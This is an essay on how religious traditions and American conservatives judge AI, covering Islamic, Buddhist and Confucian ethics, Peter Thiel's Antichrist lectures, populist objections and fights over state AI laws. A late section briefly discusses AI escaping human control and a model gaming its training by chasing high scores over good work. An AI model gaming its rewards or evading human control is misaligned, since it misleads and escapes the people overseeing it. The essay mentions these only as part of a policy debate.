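Muslims believe that God creates every person with a *fitra*, an original disposition to recognise God and the good. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad, every child is born with it, and the parents then raise the child as a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. So upbringing can obscure the fitra, and by the same reasoning, so could a chatbot that answers a child's questions all day.

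The Qur'an says of the fitra (30:30) that there is no altering God's creation. Some commentators read this as a statement of fact, and others as a command not to try. If it is a fact, no technology can destroy the fitra, and Muslims can be as calm about AI as the Baptists who deny that it will make anyone less human. People could do real damage by disobeying if it is a command. Opponents of enhancement can also cite 4:119, where Satan vows to make people alter what God has created. Jurists have never read that verse as a ban on medicine, so they still have to separate healing from alteration case by case.

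In Islamic teaching, people hold the earth as God's stewards. In the Qur'an (33:72), God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, and human beings accept it. Many commentators understand the trust as moral responsibility. If they are right, a judge who lets an AI system decide a sentence is still responsible for it, because he had no right to hand that responsibility over.

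The Qur'an warns about the effects of wealth, saying that competing for more distracts people until they reach their graves (102:1–2) and that they overstep their bounds once they think they need nobody (96:6–7). Abundance from AI could encourage that belief. But Muhammad was a merchant, Islamic law protects property and trade, and Muslims with enough savings must give a fortieth of them each year, mostly to people in need. Muslims could welcome very fast growth if the rich paid what they owed.

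Islamic teaching would make it harder for Muslims to welcome the end of work. Mohammed Ghaly, a scholar of Islamic ethics in Qatar, surveyed the tradition in *What Makes Work "Good" in the Age of Artificial Intelligence?* and put first the principle that work is inherently good for human beings. Muhammad taught that nobody eats better food than what he has earned with his own hands. He also said that if the world is ending and someone is holding a palm seedling, he should plant it if he can. Nobody will eat the dates, so the planting must have value apart from what it produces.

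Muslim scholars differ on how much modern technology should change. Seyyed Hossein Nasr, an Iranian-American philosopher, has argued since the 1960s that modern science and technology treat nature as if it were not sacred, and that this fault would remain even if people used them well. Amana Raquib and colleagues, in *Islamic Virtue-Based Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), want to reform AI by judging it against the purposes of Islamic law, which classical jurists listed as protecting religion, life, intellect, family and property. If an AI system made a country richer but weakened its people's intellect, scholars would have to decide which purpose mattered more.

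Muslim jurists have given most attention to AI in their own profession. In August 2025, Egypt's official fatwa authority held an international conference in Cairo on training muftis, the scholars who issue rulings, in the age of AI. If a student asks whether she may take out a loan that charges interest, a chatbot can tell her that interest is forbidden. A good mufti would ask what the money is for and whether she has any other way to get it, because jurists have long held that a ruling may change with circumstances. A better chatbot would ask these questions too, so the case for the mufti would then depend on his being answerable to God for what he tells her.

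### Buddhists and the habit of wanting

The Buddha taught that people have no essence, so Buddhists cannot object that AI will destroy a person's essence. In an early discourse, he divides a person into body, feeling, perception, mental habits and consciousness, and says that each changes and is not a self. He also taught that people suffer because they crave things and cling to them, including the idea of themselves. If AI changed what people are, that would be nothing new, but a Buddhist would want to know whether it made them crave more or less.

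Peter Hershock, an American philosopher in Hawaii, expects AI to make people crave more. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he argues that people who get better at getting what they want also get better at wanting. Suppose a woman's phone learns her taste so well that it never plays a song she dislikes. Soon she is annoyed by mediocre songs that wouldn't have bothered her a year earlier, and she has had less practice in listening to difficult music until she enjoys it. She has more control over what she hears but is no more content. Hershock thinks that systems built to capture attention threaten the basis of freedom, because people need attention to notice and change their habits.

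Hershock also draws a distinction, much like Ellul's, between tools, which a person can put down, and technologies, which change everyone's circumstances. Unlike Ellul, he thinks people could improve the technology by improving the intentions they build into it.

Buddhism does not treat wealth itself as the problem. In one early text, a king fails to give to the poor, and poverty leads to theft, violence and shorter lives. In *Buddhist Economics*, the Thai monk P. A. Payutto separates craving from the wholesome desire for well-being and thinks an economy should serve the second. A farmer who wants a pump to give her children clean water has a wholesome desire. GDP counts her pump and a gambling app the same way, so a Buddhist would need a different measure to tell whether growth had done any good.

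Some Buddhists are very open to changing the species because they believe there is no fixed self. James Hughes, an American sociologist and former Buddhist monk, is a transhumanist who thinks technology might help people become more compassionate. If a safe drug reduced hatred, he could ask why anyone should spend 20 years meditating to get the same result. A traditional teacher might answer that meditation also teaches people how hatred arises. *Beyond Therapy* similarly objected to getting results without the usual activity, but the Buddhist version is easier to test, because the teacher would have little left to object to if people who took the drug became kinder and stayed kind.

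Some Buddhists are also open to the possibility of machine consciousness. The Dalai Lama told scientists decades ago that he could not entirely rule out consciousness in a computer. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), argues that an excellent machine must be ethically excellent too, and should help to reduce suffering. On this view, a conscious machine would deserve compassion. This raises a worry that most evangelicals don't have: an economy that ran on billions of suffering machines would be a moral disaster even if every human in it flourished.

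### Confucians on who should do the caring

Confucius approved of growth. When a disciple asked what to do for a country with a large population, he said to make the people rich, and then to teach them (*Analects* 13.9). Mencius, his most influential successor, added that most people cannot stay virtuous without a steady livelihood. A Confucian government would have no reason to refuse the wealth AI could bring, but it would have failed if it made people rich without also teaching them.

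Confucius's followers disagreed about human nature. Mencius thought everyone is born with the beginnings of goodness, and pointed out that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would be alarmed. Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought people are born selfish and become good only through teaching and ritual. Both believed that goodness takes years of practice within relationships. Two modern American interpreters, Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, argue that a person *is* the roles she lives, as a daughter, teacher or friend, with no separate self underneath. Other scholars think this reads too much into the texts.

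Confucius complained that people in his day thought feeding their parents was enough to honour them. He said that people feed dogs and horses too, and that without reverence there is no difference (Analects 2.7). Suppose a son in Shanghai buys his widowed mother a robot that cooks, reminds her to take her pills and chats with her about the opera. She is healthier, but he visits less. A Catholic might worry that nobody in her life really knows her. A Confucian would also worry about the son, and would do so even if he had hired a kind human nurse instead, because he becomes a good man partly by looking after her himself.

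The Confucian duty to care for parents with reverence can be harsh. For most of Chinese history, the son got the credit for reverence while his wife did much of the washing and lifting. A robot that turns a heavy parent in bed could free both of them to sit and talk with the parent.

In Analects 9.3, Confucius suggests how to tell a good saving of money or effort from a bad one. Ritual called for a linen cap, but people had begun to wear silk because it was more economical, and he did the same. Ritual also called for bowing before climbing the steps to the hall. When people began bowing at the top instead, he thought it arrogant and kept bowing at the bottom. The cap was only equipment, but the bow expressed respect. By this standard, the son may let a machine do the lifting but should make the telephone call himself. Some cases are harder, such as cooking for a parent, which can be a practical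 task or an expression of respect, depending on the family.

Pak-Hang Wong, in *Rituals and Machines* (2019), proposes ritual as a remedy for moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities that people no longer use. Families and schools would reserve certain acts for people even when machines could do them more cheaply. Other Confucians want to improve the machines. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu has suggested building robots that follow Confucian virtues such as loyalty to their role. Such a robot might tell a son that his mother has been asking for him.

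### What the traditions share

People in all these traditions worry that AI will weaken necessary habits and offer an easy substitute for difficult relationships, and that wealth will become an end in itself. Someone can have these worries without believing that human nature is fixed. Hershock has them, though he denies that there is a self. Xunzi, who thought people are born bad, could have had them too.

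These traditions can share a worry and still disagree about the remedy. A Baptist minister might be satisfied if someone from the church visited the widow in Shanghai every day, but a Confucian would still ask where her son was. If he did visit, a Buddhist might ask whether he came out of love or fear of what the neighbours would think.

Objections to altering the species depend much more on beliefs about human nature than objections to AI companions for children do. Catholics, evangelicals and those Muslims who take the verse on God's creation as a command object most readily. Jews who accept Akiva's argument about the loaves have a weaker objection, and a Buddhist transhumanist may have none. A ban on AI companions for children could therefore attract support from every tradition, while a ban on genetic enhancement would divide them. The traditions also disagree about the nature of machines.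 Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports Samuel's view that AI cannot be conscious in the way humans are. The Dalai Lama was not prepared to say the same about computers in general.

Belief in a fixed human nature can also be reassuring. The evangelicals who think God settled human nature also think no machine can undo it, so for them the worst AI can do is make people live badly. If Ames and Rosemont are right that people are made entirely of their roles, nothing of a person would survive the loss of those roles. A Confucian who agrees with them therefore has more reason than these evangelicals to fear a robot that takes over the role of a son.

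## Religious and conservative arguments for faster growth

Rabbi Akiva's argument about the loaves also supports technology. If God left the world unfinished, inventors are helping to finish it. Many Christians reason similarly, and some of them believe that slowing AI down would mean neglecting a duty.

### Invention as a share in creation

John Paul II taught in *Laborem Exercens* that people share in the Creator's activity through their work. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called the human being a "created co-creator", meaning that God made people able to make new things. Friedrich Dessauer, a German Catholic who pioneered the medical use of X-rays, thought that inventors discover solutions God has already made possible. He was arguing against a pessimism about machines that had spread among German thinkers, including Christians, according to *Prometheus and Christ*, an essay on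 Christian philosophers of technology.

On this account, making things is part of human nature, so banning a whole field of invention could do some of the damage that critics fear from AI. But this doesn't mean that every invention is good. In *Educating in the Age of AI*, Vera (2026) counts technologies as part of the world God is creating and redeeming, but denies that they are neutral. For example, cars can make people more individualistic, and drivers need good habits to resist this.

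The duty to heal and feed is a more urgent reason for speed. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says he will judge people by whether they fed the hungry and looked after the sick. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. A Christian who could make a good vaccine available a year sooner would need a very strong reason not to. Evangelicals have a further motive, since AI can help Bible translators. In *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) reports that about 2,660 languages lacked adequate access to Christian scripture in mid-2025, and that nobody had begun a translation into 686 of them.

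A religious critic can answer from the Book of Exodus that skill may be a gift from God, but people can still use it to make an idol. God fills the craftsman Bezalel with skill to build a holy tent, and in the next chapter the Israelites melt down their earrings to make a golden calf.

The two arguments also lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose a chemist asks an AI model for a malaria drug and the model designs one that works. The children who take it recover, so anyone who cares about the duty to heal should be delighted. But if people share in creation by inventing, the chemist has lost her share, because she invented nothing. A believer who values that share would prefer tools that leave her some of the inventing.

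### Peter Thiel on stagnation

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, makes the most elaborate religious case for technology. In his 2015 *First Things* essay "Against Edenism", he observed that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, and argued that there is no way back to the garden. He estimated that the Neolithic world could support about 10 million people in rural comfort, and argued that the 10 billion he expected in the next century would need advanced technology.

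Thiel also thought stagnation would damage politics. Without technological progress, he wrote, "there must be a loser for every winner". He doubted that democracy could survive this, because it depends on compromises from which both sides gain. This is partly a claim about character, since people who can gain only at their neighbours' expense have more reason to resent them.

His evidence is weaker than his logic. He cited the drop in calories eaten by people in rural India since 1970 as a sign that progress in farming had slowed. But the economists Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze found that calorie consumption fell even as Indians' incomes rose, perhaps because fewer people did heavy labour. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still a peaceful democracy, though it has benefited from other countries' inventions.

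In the essay, Thiel says that God works through people to build the kingdom of heaven, and that they can achieve part of it now. He even defends Goethe's Faust, who neglects his soul while reclaiming land from the sea, because in the Bible the sea is home to the monster Leviathan and stands for chaos. In 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that the word "nature" does not occur in the Old Testament, and that he understands the biblical tradition as being about overcoming nature. So he answers people who fear for human nature by denying that believers should want to preserve it as it is.

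Thiel also thinks the critics are wrong about what would replace faith in technology. In an interview quoted by The American Conservative, he said that people who lost that faith would "become fully epicurean" rather than recover a medieval sense of purpose. He means that they would accept a world ruled by chance and make themselves comfortable in it.

### The Antichrist as a regulator

In September 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the tyrant who, in Christian tradition, deceives the world before Christ returns. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

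He reasons that people's fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI will make them want someone to stop the dangerous research everywhere. Only a world government could do that, and if it turned tyrannical, nobody could escape it. He cites Paul's warning that destruction will come just when people are saying "peace and safety". The Catholic Herald (2026) reconstructs a further step in his argument, in which new technology keeps power divided among several states, so a world that stopped inventing would drift towards a single ruler.

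Readers who have never thought about the Antichrist can take much of this argument seriously. A permanent worldwide halt to AI would probably require inspectors in every large data centre, and governments rarely give up such powers. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic evangelical account, adds that frightened people are vulnerable to anyone who promises them safety.

But technology can also help a tyrant, as Thiel's own writing shows. In First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), he and Sam Wolfe interpret *New Atlantis*, Francis Bacon's 1626 story about an island run by scientists. They conclude that the Antichrist secretly governs the island and will use its aircraft and submarines to conquer the world. They can hardly imagine anyone doing so without such machines. Compact raises a similar possibility about AI, borrowing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's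 term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A singleton might arise if one AI project got far enough ahead of its rivals. If that could happen, an unrestrained race might produce the world state Thiel fears. He would then have reason to want many competitors, and a slower pace might make it easier to keep them.

The argument also has little bearing on modest rules. A law that made companies wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one would not need a world government. Yet Thiel calls the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this ends the discussion, because nobody can debate the details of a regulation with people who think its authors serve the Antichrist. Lichtenberg also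 notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the officials who would regulate Thiel's companies. The resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* complained that he turned the Gospel into a tool for geopolitical analysis. In July, he and Wolfe argued in First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* that Pope Benedict XVI had privately believed he was living in the end times. They suggested that Benedict saw signs of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped a shared global ethic would bring world peace. A Christian critic can reply that Jesus blessed peacemakers, so wanting peace is hardly a sign of the Antichrist.

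Thiel and Wolfe rely heavily on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a kindly humanitarian who offers each church what it has always wanted. As Lichtenberg points out, the Antichrist is exposed when an old monk asks him what he believes about Christ and he cannot answer. By that test, someone who promised salvation through technology would be as suspect as someone who promised it through regulation.

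### Transhumanists who expect a resurrection

Some believers expect technology to play a part in salvation. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught in 1844 that God was once a man and that people can become like him. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, conclude that human nature is unfinished and that God has given people science as one means of completing it, and even of raising the dead. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints does not endorse the association. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association, which draws on several churches, believe Christ calls people to help renew creation by working against illness, hunger and death.

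The religious case for extending life is stronger than most Christians would expect. Paul called death the last enemy, and Jesus raised Lazarus from the tomb. Most Christians think a surgeon who gives a patient ten more years is doing God's work, and they would struggle to say how many extra years would be too many. If God means to transform people anyway, changing the body need not violate the nature he gave them.

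An older version of the idea began from the conservative premise that the living owe a debt to the dead. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian, thought it shameful for people to enjoy progress while the ancestors who made it possible remained dead. He wanted all of humanity to work on bringing them back to life.

Critics reply that a longer life is a poor substitute for a better one. The Southern Baptist theologian Mohler (2025), in *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity*, quotes Thiel himself as objecting that transhumanists would change only the body, when the soul needs changing too. Mohler agrees, and thinks no technology can promise such a complete transformation. Pope Leo would say that only grace can bring it about. A Christian transhumanist can answer that God already works through doctors and could work through engineers too.

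Transhumanists have a harder time explaining how technology could raise everyone from the dead. Christians believe God can raise even a medieval peasant who left no trace, but engineers would need some record of the person, and even a good record might not be enough. A model trained on a dead woman's letters might talk very much like her and comfort her grandchildren without bringing her back to life.

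### Growth for the sake of families

Market conservatives usually defend growth for more ordinary reasons. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that growth supports the family and protects the nation's liberty, and calls innovation, growth and prosperity "core conservative goods". It says most conservative voters care less about T. S. Eliot or the Latin Mass than about affording a house and seeing their children do better than they did. It also warns that if conservatives crush AI, China's Communist Party will win.

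The essay revives the "fusionism" of Frank Meyer, a political theorist who argued in the 1960s that American conservatives need both freedom and virtue. It admits that technology without a strong culture can corrode families and communities. But it argues that the world now changes too fast for parents to simply hand down the way things are, so each generation has to rebuild its connection with the past. AI could help, for instance by giving a child lessons in classical subjects that the local school has dropped.

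The American record is less encouraging, because decades of growth did not keep families together on the whole. Output per person has more than doubled since 1970, while the share of children living with two parents has fallen from about 85 percent to about 70. Growth may not have caused the decline, and money may well help a family stay together, since college graduates, who earn more, are also more likely to marry and stay married.

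A religious critic might quote Deuteronomy, where Moses warns the Israelites that once they have good houses and full stomachs, they will forget God and credit their own strength. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* makes a political version of this warning. It argues that America should build AI, but that markets, though good at discovering prices, are not enough to preserve a republic.

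Thayer tries to answer such objections. He calls AI a potential "engine of abundance" and wants the government to speed up the uses that help families most, such as earlier cancer diagnosis and cheaper groceries. He would give machines the jobs that harm the people who do them, including deep-sea welding, bomb disposal and the first review of child abuse images. But he values efficiency only for the ends it serves, and he wants age checks for chatbots and parental control over AI companions. He also attacks transhumanism and names Thiel, who hesitated when Douthat asked him whether the human race should survive.

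Thayer therefore argues for growth within limits, but his main limit is difficult to apply. He wants AI to assist workers without replacing them, and suggests that a self-driving truck could take over at night while the driver sleeps. But once the truck can drive safely alone at night, its owner may see little reason to pay someone to drive it by day. A law could require the driver to stay, but it would sacrifice some of the abundance Thayer hopes for.

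### Dean Ball's divided view

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has conflicting views about how far AI should go. In a passage quoted by Compact, he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new forms of civilisation. This intrigues him as a classical liberal, someone who wants government to do as little as possible, but frightens him as a conservative, because he distrusts grand projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones. He opposes nearly all AI regulation but has argued for guardrails against catastrophe.

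Many religious thinkers would reject his starting point. Catholics have generally followed Aristotle in thinking that people are political by nature. If they are right, citizens who serve on juries and argue at town meetings are exercising a human capacity, and an AI system that did these things for them would leave them less developed, however well it governed. A classical liberal could reply that most people deal with the state more through paperwork, such as tax forms, than through this kind of participation.

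Ball's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is helpful because it allows for both growth and loss. He thinks the Industrial Revolution ended well, although a reasonable person might have opposed it. But wages lagged behind output for decades. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. A weaver who lost his trade in 1810 probably died before ordinary workers gained much.

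Religious conservatives also helped to improve the outcome of industrialization. Lord Shaftesbury, a Tory and a devout evangelical, campaigned for the 1847 law that limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. British industry kept growing afterward. The precedent therefore supports welcoming new machines while campaigning for rules on their use at least as much as it supports leaving them unregulated.

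### The view from Manila

In poorer countries, some religious educators worry more about being left without AI than about what it will do to them. In July 2026, leaders of Anglican colleges from around the world met in Manila. Michael DeLashmutt, an American theologian who spoke there, describes the meeting in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila* (Religion News Service). The organisers had surveyed 30 leaders from 12 countries beforehand. North Americans were especially concerned about the environment and the nature of higher education, while leaders from the global South more often mentioned cost, infrastructure and fair access. Twenty-four of the 30 institutions already used AI in teaching. DeLashmutt acknowledges that the survey was small and that nearly half the answers came from India.

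He concludes that principled resistance to AI can become "a luxury good". A professor at a rich university can refuse to use AI and still have a vast library, small classes and a research assistant. At Women's Christian College in Chennai, students use AI to help make teaching materials available in languages that have few of them. He paraphrases a Kenyan colleague as saying that what one person sees as a shortcut may be the only path another has.

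This is a good answer to critics who assume that AI always replaces a better human practice. A student in Chennai who gets her first chemistry textbook in her own language has not given up anything she used to read. She may develop abilities she would otherwise never have had, so AI would be helping her human nature to flourish.

DeLashmutt acknowledges that AI has drawbacks, including its energy and water use and its badly paid labour, and that it may deepen the inequality he wants it to reduce. A religious critic could add that human teachers might become a luxury. If AI tutors are cheap and good enough, governments may stop training teachers for poor schools, while rich parents keep paying for people who know their children. The critic would want AI tutors to supplement teachers, with a commitment to hire those teachers as well.

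The argument from Manila also supports access to AI more clearly than it supports speed. Today's translation tools will still work if companies take longer to build the next model, and a poor college may gain more from a cheap subscription and reliable electricity than from a more capable system. Speed matters more to people waiting for something nobody has yet invented, such as a parent whose child has a disease without a cure.

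## The populist right's objection to the power of AI companies

Populists on the American right care a great deal about who owns AI models, although a model can be useful whoever owns it. They expect a few companies to take most of the gains from AI while workers, families and towns bear the losses, and they doubt that people who depend on those companies for an income can still govern themselves.

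According to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist right in Washington, in September 2025 that AI on its present course only strengthens "the people who are already the most powerful in the world". Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who hosts the show *War Room*, expects wealthy tech interests to impose "technofeudalism". He is comparing ordinary Americans to peasants who worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. But lords needed their peasants, who could demand better pay after the Black Death because so few of them were left, while the owner of machines that did all the work would not need any workers.

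Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, compared AI to a runaway train when he spoke to The American Conservative, and said that even the people who build it don't know where it will end up. He thinks AI is already hurting children, workers and communities.

### The lesson of the factory towns

Populists distrust promises of wealth from AI partly because they remember the promises made about freer trade in the 1990s. Leaders of both parties said it would make the country richer, and many economists said the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. Americans did get cheaper clothes and televisions. But between 2000 and 2010 the United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs, partly to Chinese imports and partly to automation, and the losers got little compensation.

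When a furniture factory closes, a man who has worked there since high school may find a warehouse job an hour away for less money. The diner where he ate with his friends closes too, the school loses the taxes that paid for its band, and his children move to a city. Shoppers across the country may together save more than he lost, so economists can correctly record a gain. But a cheque for his lost wages would not give him back the work of making something his town was known for.

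AI could do similar damage in different places. It may first affect office workers in big cities, who might get help sooner because they have more political influence than furniture workers did. But furniture workers could at least look for other jobs, and transformative AI might leave very few.

At the conference, Michael Toscano, a campaigner for children's safety online, drew on *The Great Transformation* (1944) by the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi described a "double movement", in which markets treat people as mere labour and society then mobilises to protect them. The ten-hour law that Lord Shaftesbury campaigned for fits this pattern. Toscano wants the Trump administration to give both sides a place inside the government to negotiate, a much milder demand than Bannon's rhetoric suggests. Polanyi blamed the rise of fascism partly on a deadlock between the two sides, so Toscano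 has a good reason to want talks early.

### Citizens who live on payments

In a speech to the same conference, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described what he thinks AI companies are planning. In his account, machines will do all the work, the companies will earn all the income and pay most of it in tax, and the government will send everyone a generous payment. He puts the cost at $20 trillion a year, nearly two-thirds of what the American economy now produces, and asks whether the companies would keep paying for generations. He also fears that husbands and wives would lose one of their reasons to rely on each other.

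People who live on government payments can still have political power. American pensioners live largely on public money, and politicians are afraid to cross them. But taxes on millions of workers and firms fund those pensions, and none of these taxpayers can threaten the government alone. If five companies paid nearly all the taxes, a president who wanted to break one of them up would have to consider whether doing so would put next month's payments at risk.

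This objection is about who owns the machines, so wider ownership might answer it. Citizens who held shares in the AI companies through a public fund would receive income from their own assets instead of somebody else's. The American Conservative reports that both the sceptics and the optimists on the right are split over whether the government should take stakes in AI firms. Citizens would still depend on the officials who ran the fund, which is a problem for populists who distrust the federal government as much as they distrust Silicon Valley.

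### Power and human nature

The populist objection is separate from the claim that AI damages human nature. If every county owned its own AI system and shared the income equally, Bannon would have much less to complain about, but a husband who let the system write his apologies might harm his character just as much. Blum (2025), in *Trump, The Tech Right and Christian Nationalists*, similarly distinguishes populists who fear rule by a tech oligarchy, such as the philosopher Patrick Deneen, from Christians whose objection is spiritual. The writer Rod Dreher, who belongs to the second group, has called AI "demonic".

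Both objections involve hostility to transhumanism. Rachel Bovard, who opened the conference, said there could be "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". Hawley told the conference that "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth" and that AI threatens his liberty. Equal citizenship would be hard to defend if people came to value one another for their abilities and only the rich could buy better ones. Joe Allen, who covers the subject for *War Room* and wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023), describes transhumanism as a merger of people with machines that has already begun with smartphones. That definition makes nearly everyone a transhumanist to some degree, so the word becomes less useful for identifying an enemy.

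Many populists think Marc Andreessen proved the industry's contempt. In November 2025, Pope Leo wrote on X that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and he asked the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Andreessen cast the pope as a scold by replying with a picture of a magazine interviewer looking smug as she questioned the actress Sydney Sweeney about a jeans advertisement. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* (2025) reports that he responded to criticism by repeatedly reposting the picture, and later deleted his reply to the pope.

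Andreessen's joke is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the moral request he mocked was very mild. The pope had not asked anyone to stop or even slow down, and he had begun with a compliment that many religious optimists would endorse.

The Chronicles article divides the right into humanists and transhumanists, and counts Vice President JD Vance among the transhumanists because he said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The remark doesn't show that he is one, because a politician can dismiss safety worries to pursue economic growth or a stronger army without wanting to change the human species.

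### Pride and inherited flaws

Some conservatives trace the risk of AI escaping human control to human nature. *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in the Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, calls the problem of aligning AI with good goals "original sin in silicon". The author argues that people have flawed intentions, so the systems they make may inherit those flaws and act on them with superhuman ability. America's founders limited the power of government because they knew that men are not angels, and the author thinks AI needs limits for the same reason.

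The analogy is partly right, because AI models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of lying and manipulation. But a model can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with sin, for instance if its training rewards high scores instead of the good work the scores should measure. The founders also relied on people of roughly equal ability to keep each other in check, which would not work on a machine far cleverer than all of them. The author seems to see this, and says that people might choose not to build capabilities that could escape their control.

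Miller puts more weight on pride. He calls superintelligence a "false god" and says that its builders, having rejected traditional religion, want a machine to save them. He thinks it would probably kill everyone, but spends most of his speech on what it would ruin even if people survived, including education, work and marriage. He wants a worldwide ban and wants people to treat the developers as traitors to their species.

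On the forum LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write, Kaj Sotala objected that Miller was demonising much of the AI safety community along with the companies. Miller answered that stigma is the main power ordinary people have over the industry. That may be true, but many of the people who best understand the danger work in the industry, and they are less likely to speak up if the public already sees them as traitors.

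### Three camps and the fight over state laws

The right's three camps have fought most openly over preemption, or whether a federal law should stop states from making their own rules on AI. The optimists support preemption because having to satisfy 50 legislatures would slow companies down. The sceptics, who include Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, want states to be free to act as long as Congress hasn't acted. The pro-business middle usually sides with the optimists but gives way when voters are angry. On data centres, for example, many of its members ask companies to pay more for their electricity but won't support tighter limits on construction.

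In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of his best-known allies in Congress, joined Bannon in opposing it, and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, objected on religious and moral grounds. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with nearly every Republican voting to remove it. By November Republican leaders were trying again to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

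Congress has since moved towards a trade that would give companies uniform rules and the public some federal protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

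The essay in The American Mind offers conservatives a sensible way to judge such trades. It supports letting states experiment with AI policy but argues that threats to human survival need national and international rules. By that standard, Congress could set the rules for the most powerful models and still let Utah decide what chatbots may say to children.

### September 2026 and after

In September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace. Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that he wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called AI risk a "HOAX". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) adds that Trump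 asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. Many populists share his suspicion, since large companies can sometimes use rules to keep out small rivals.

The next day Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the Future of Life Institute organised the event to press Congress to act faster. The institute had published 33 shared principles in March. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile demanding a vote on their own AI bill. But by the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

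Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in November. Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluations of AI companies and legal liability for the harm they cause (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). But Trump can veto any bill, and Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Hawley and other Republican sceptics could matter more now than when their party was in the majority.

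Federal preemption of state AI laws is still unsettled. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, the optimists need Congress to act, and they have probably already missed their best chance of getting what they wanted there.

### What voters and believers think

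Polls differ on which party worries more about AI. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both, and Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats. When Pew asked about 5,000 adults the same question in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Democrats were much more worried than Republicans in the two national polls from September 2026 described earlier, on the speed of AI and the seriousness of its risks.

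Some of the difference must come from the wording, because people can dislike AI in daily life without thinking its risks are very serious. The order of the results also suggests that people worry more about AI when the other party is in the White House. If so, Republican voters may become more sceptical again under a Democratic president, and Hawley's support among them is less secure than it looks.

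Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so the figure would include voters who were angry only about their electricity bills.

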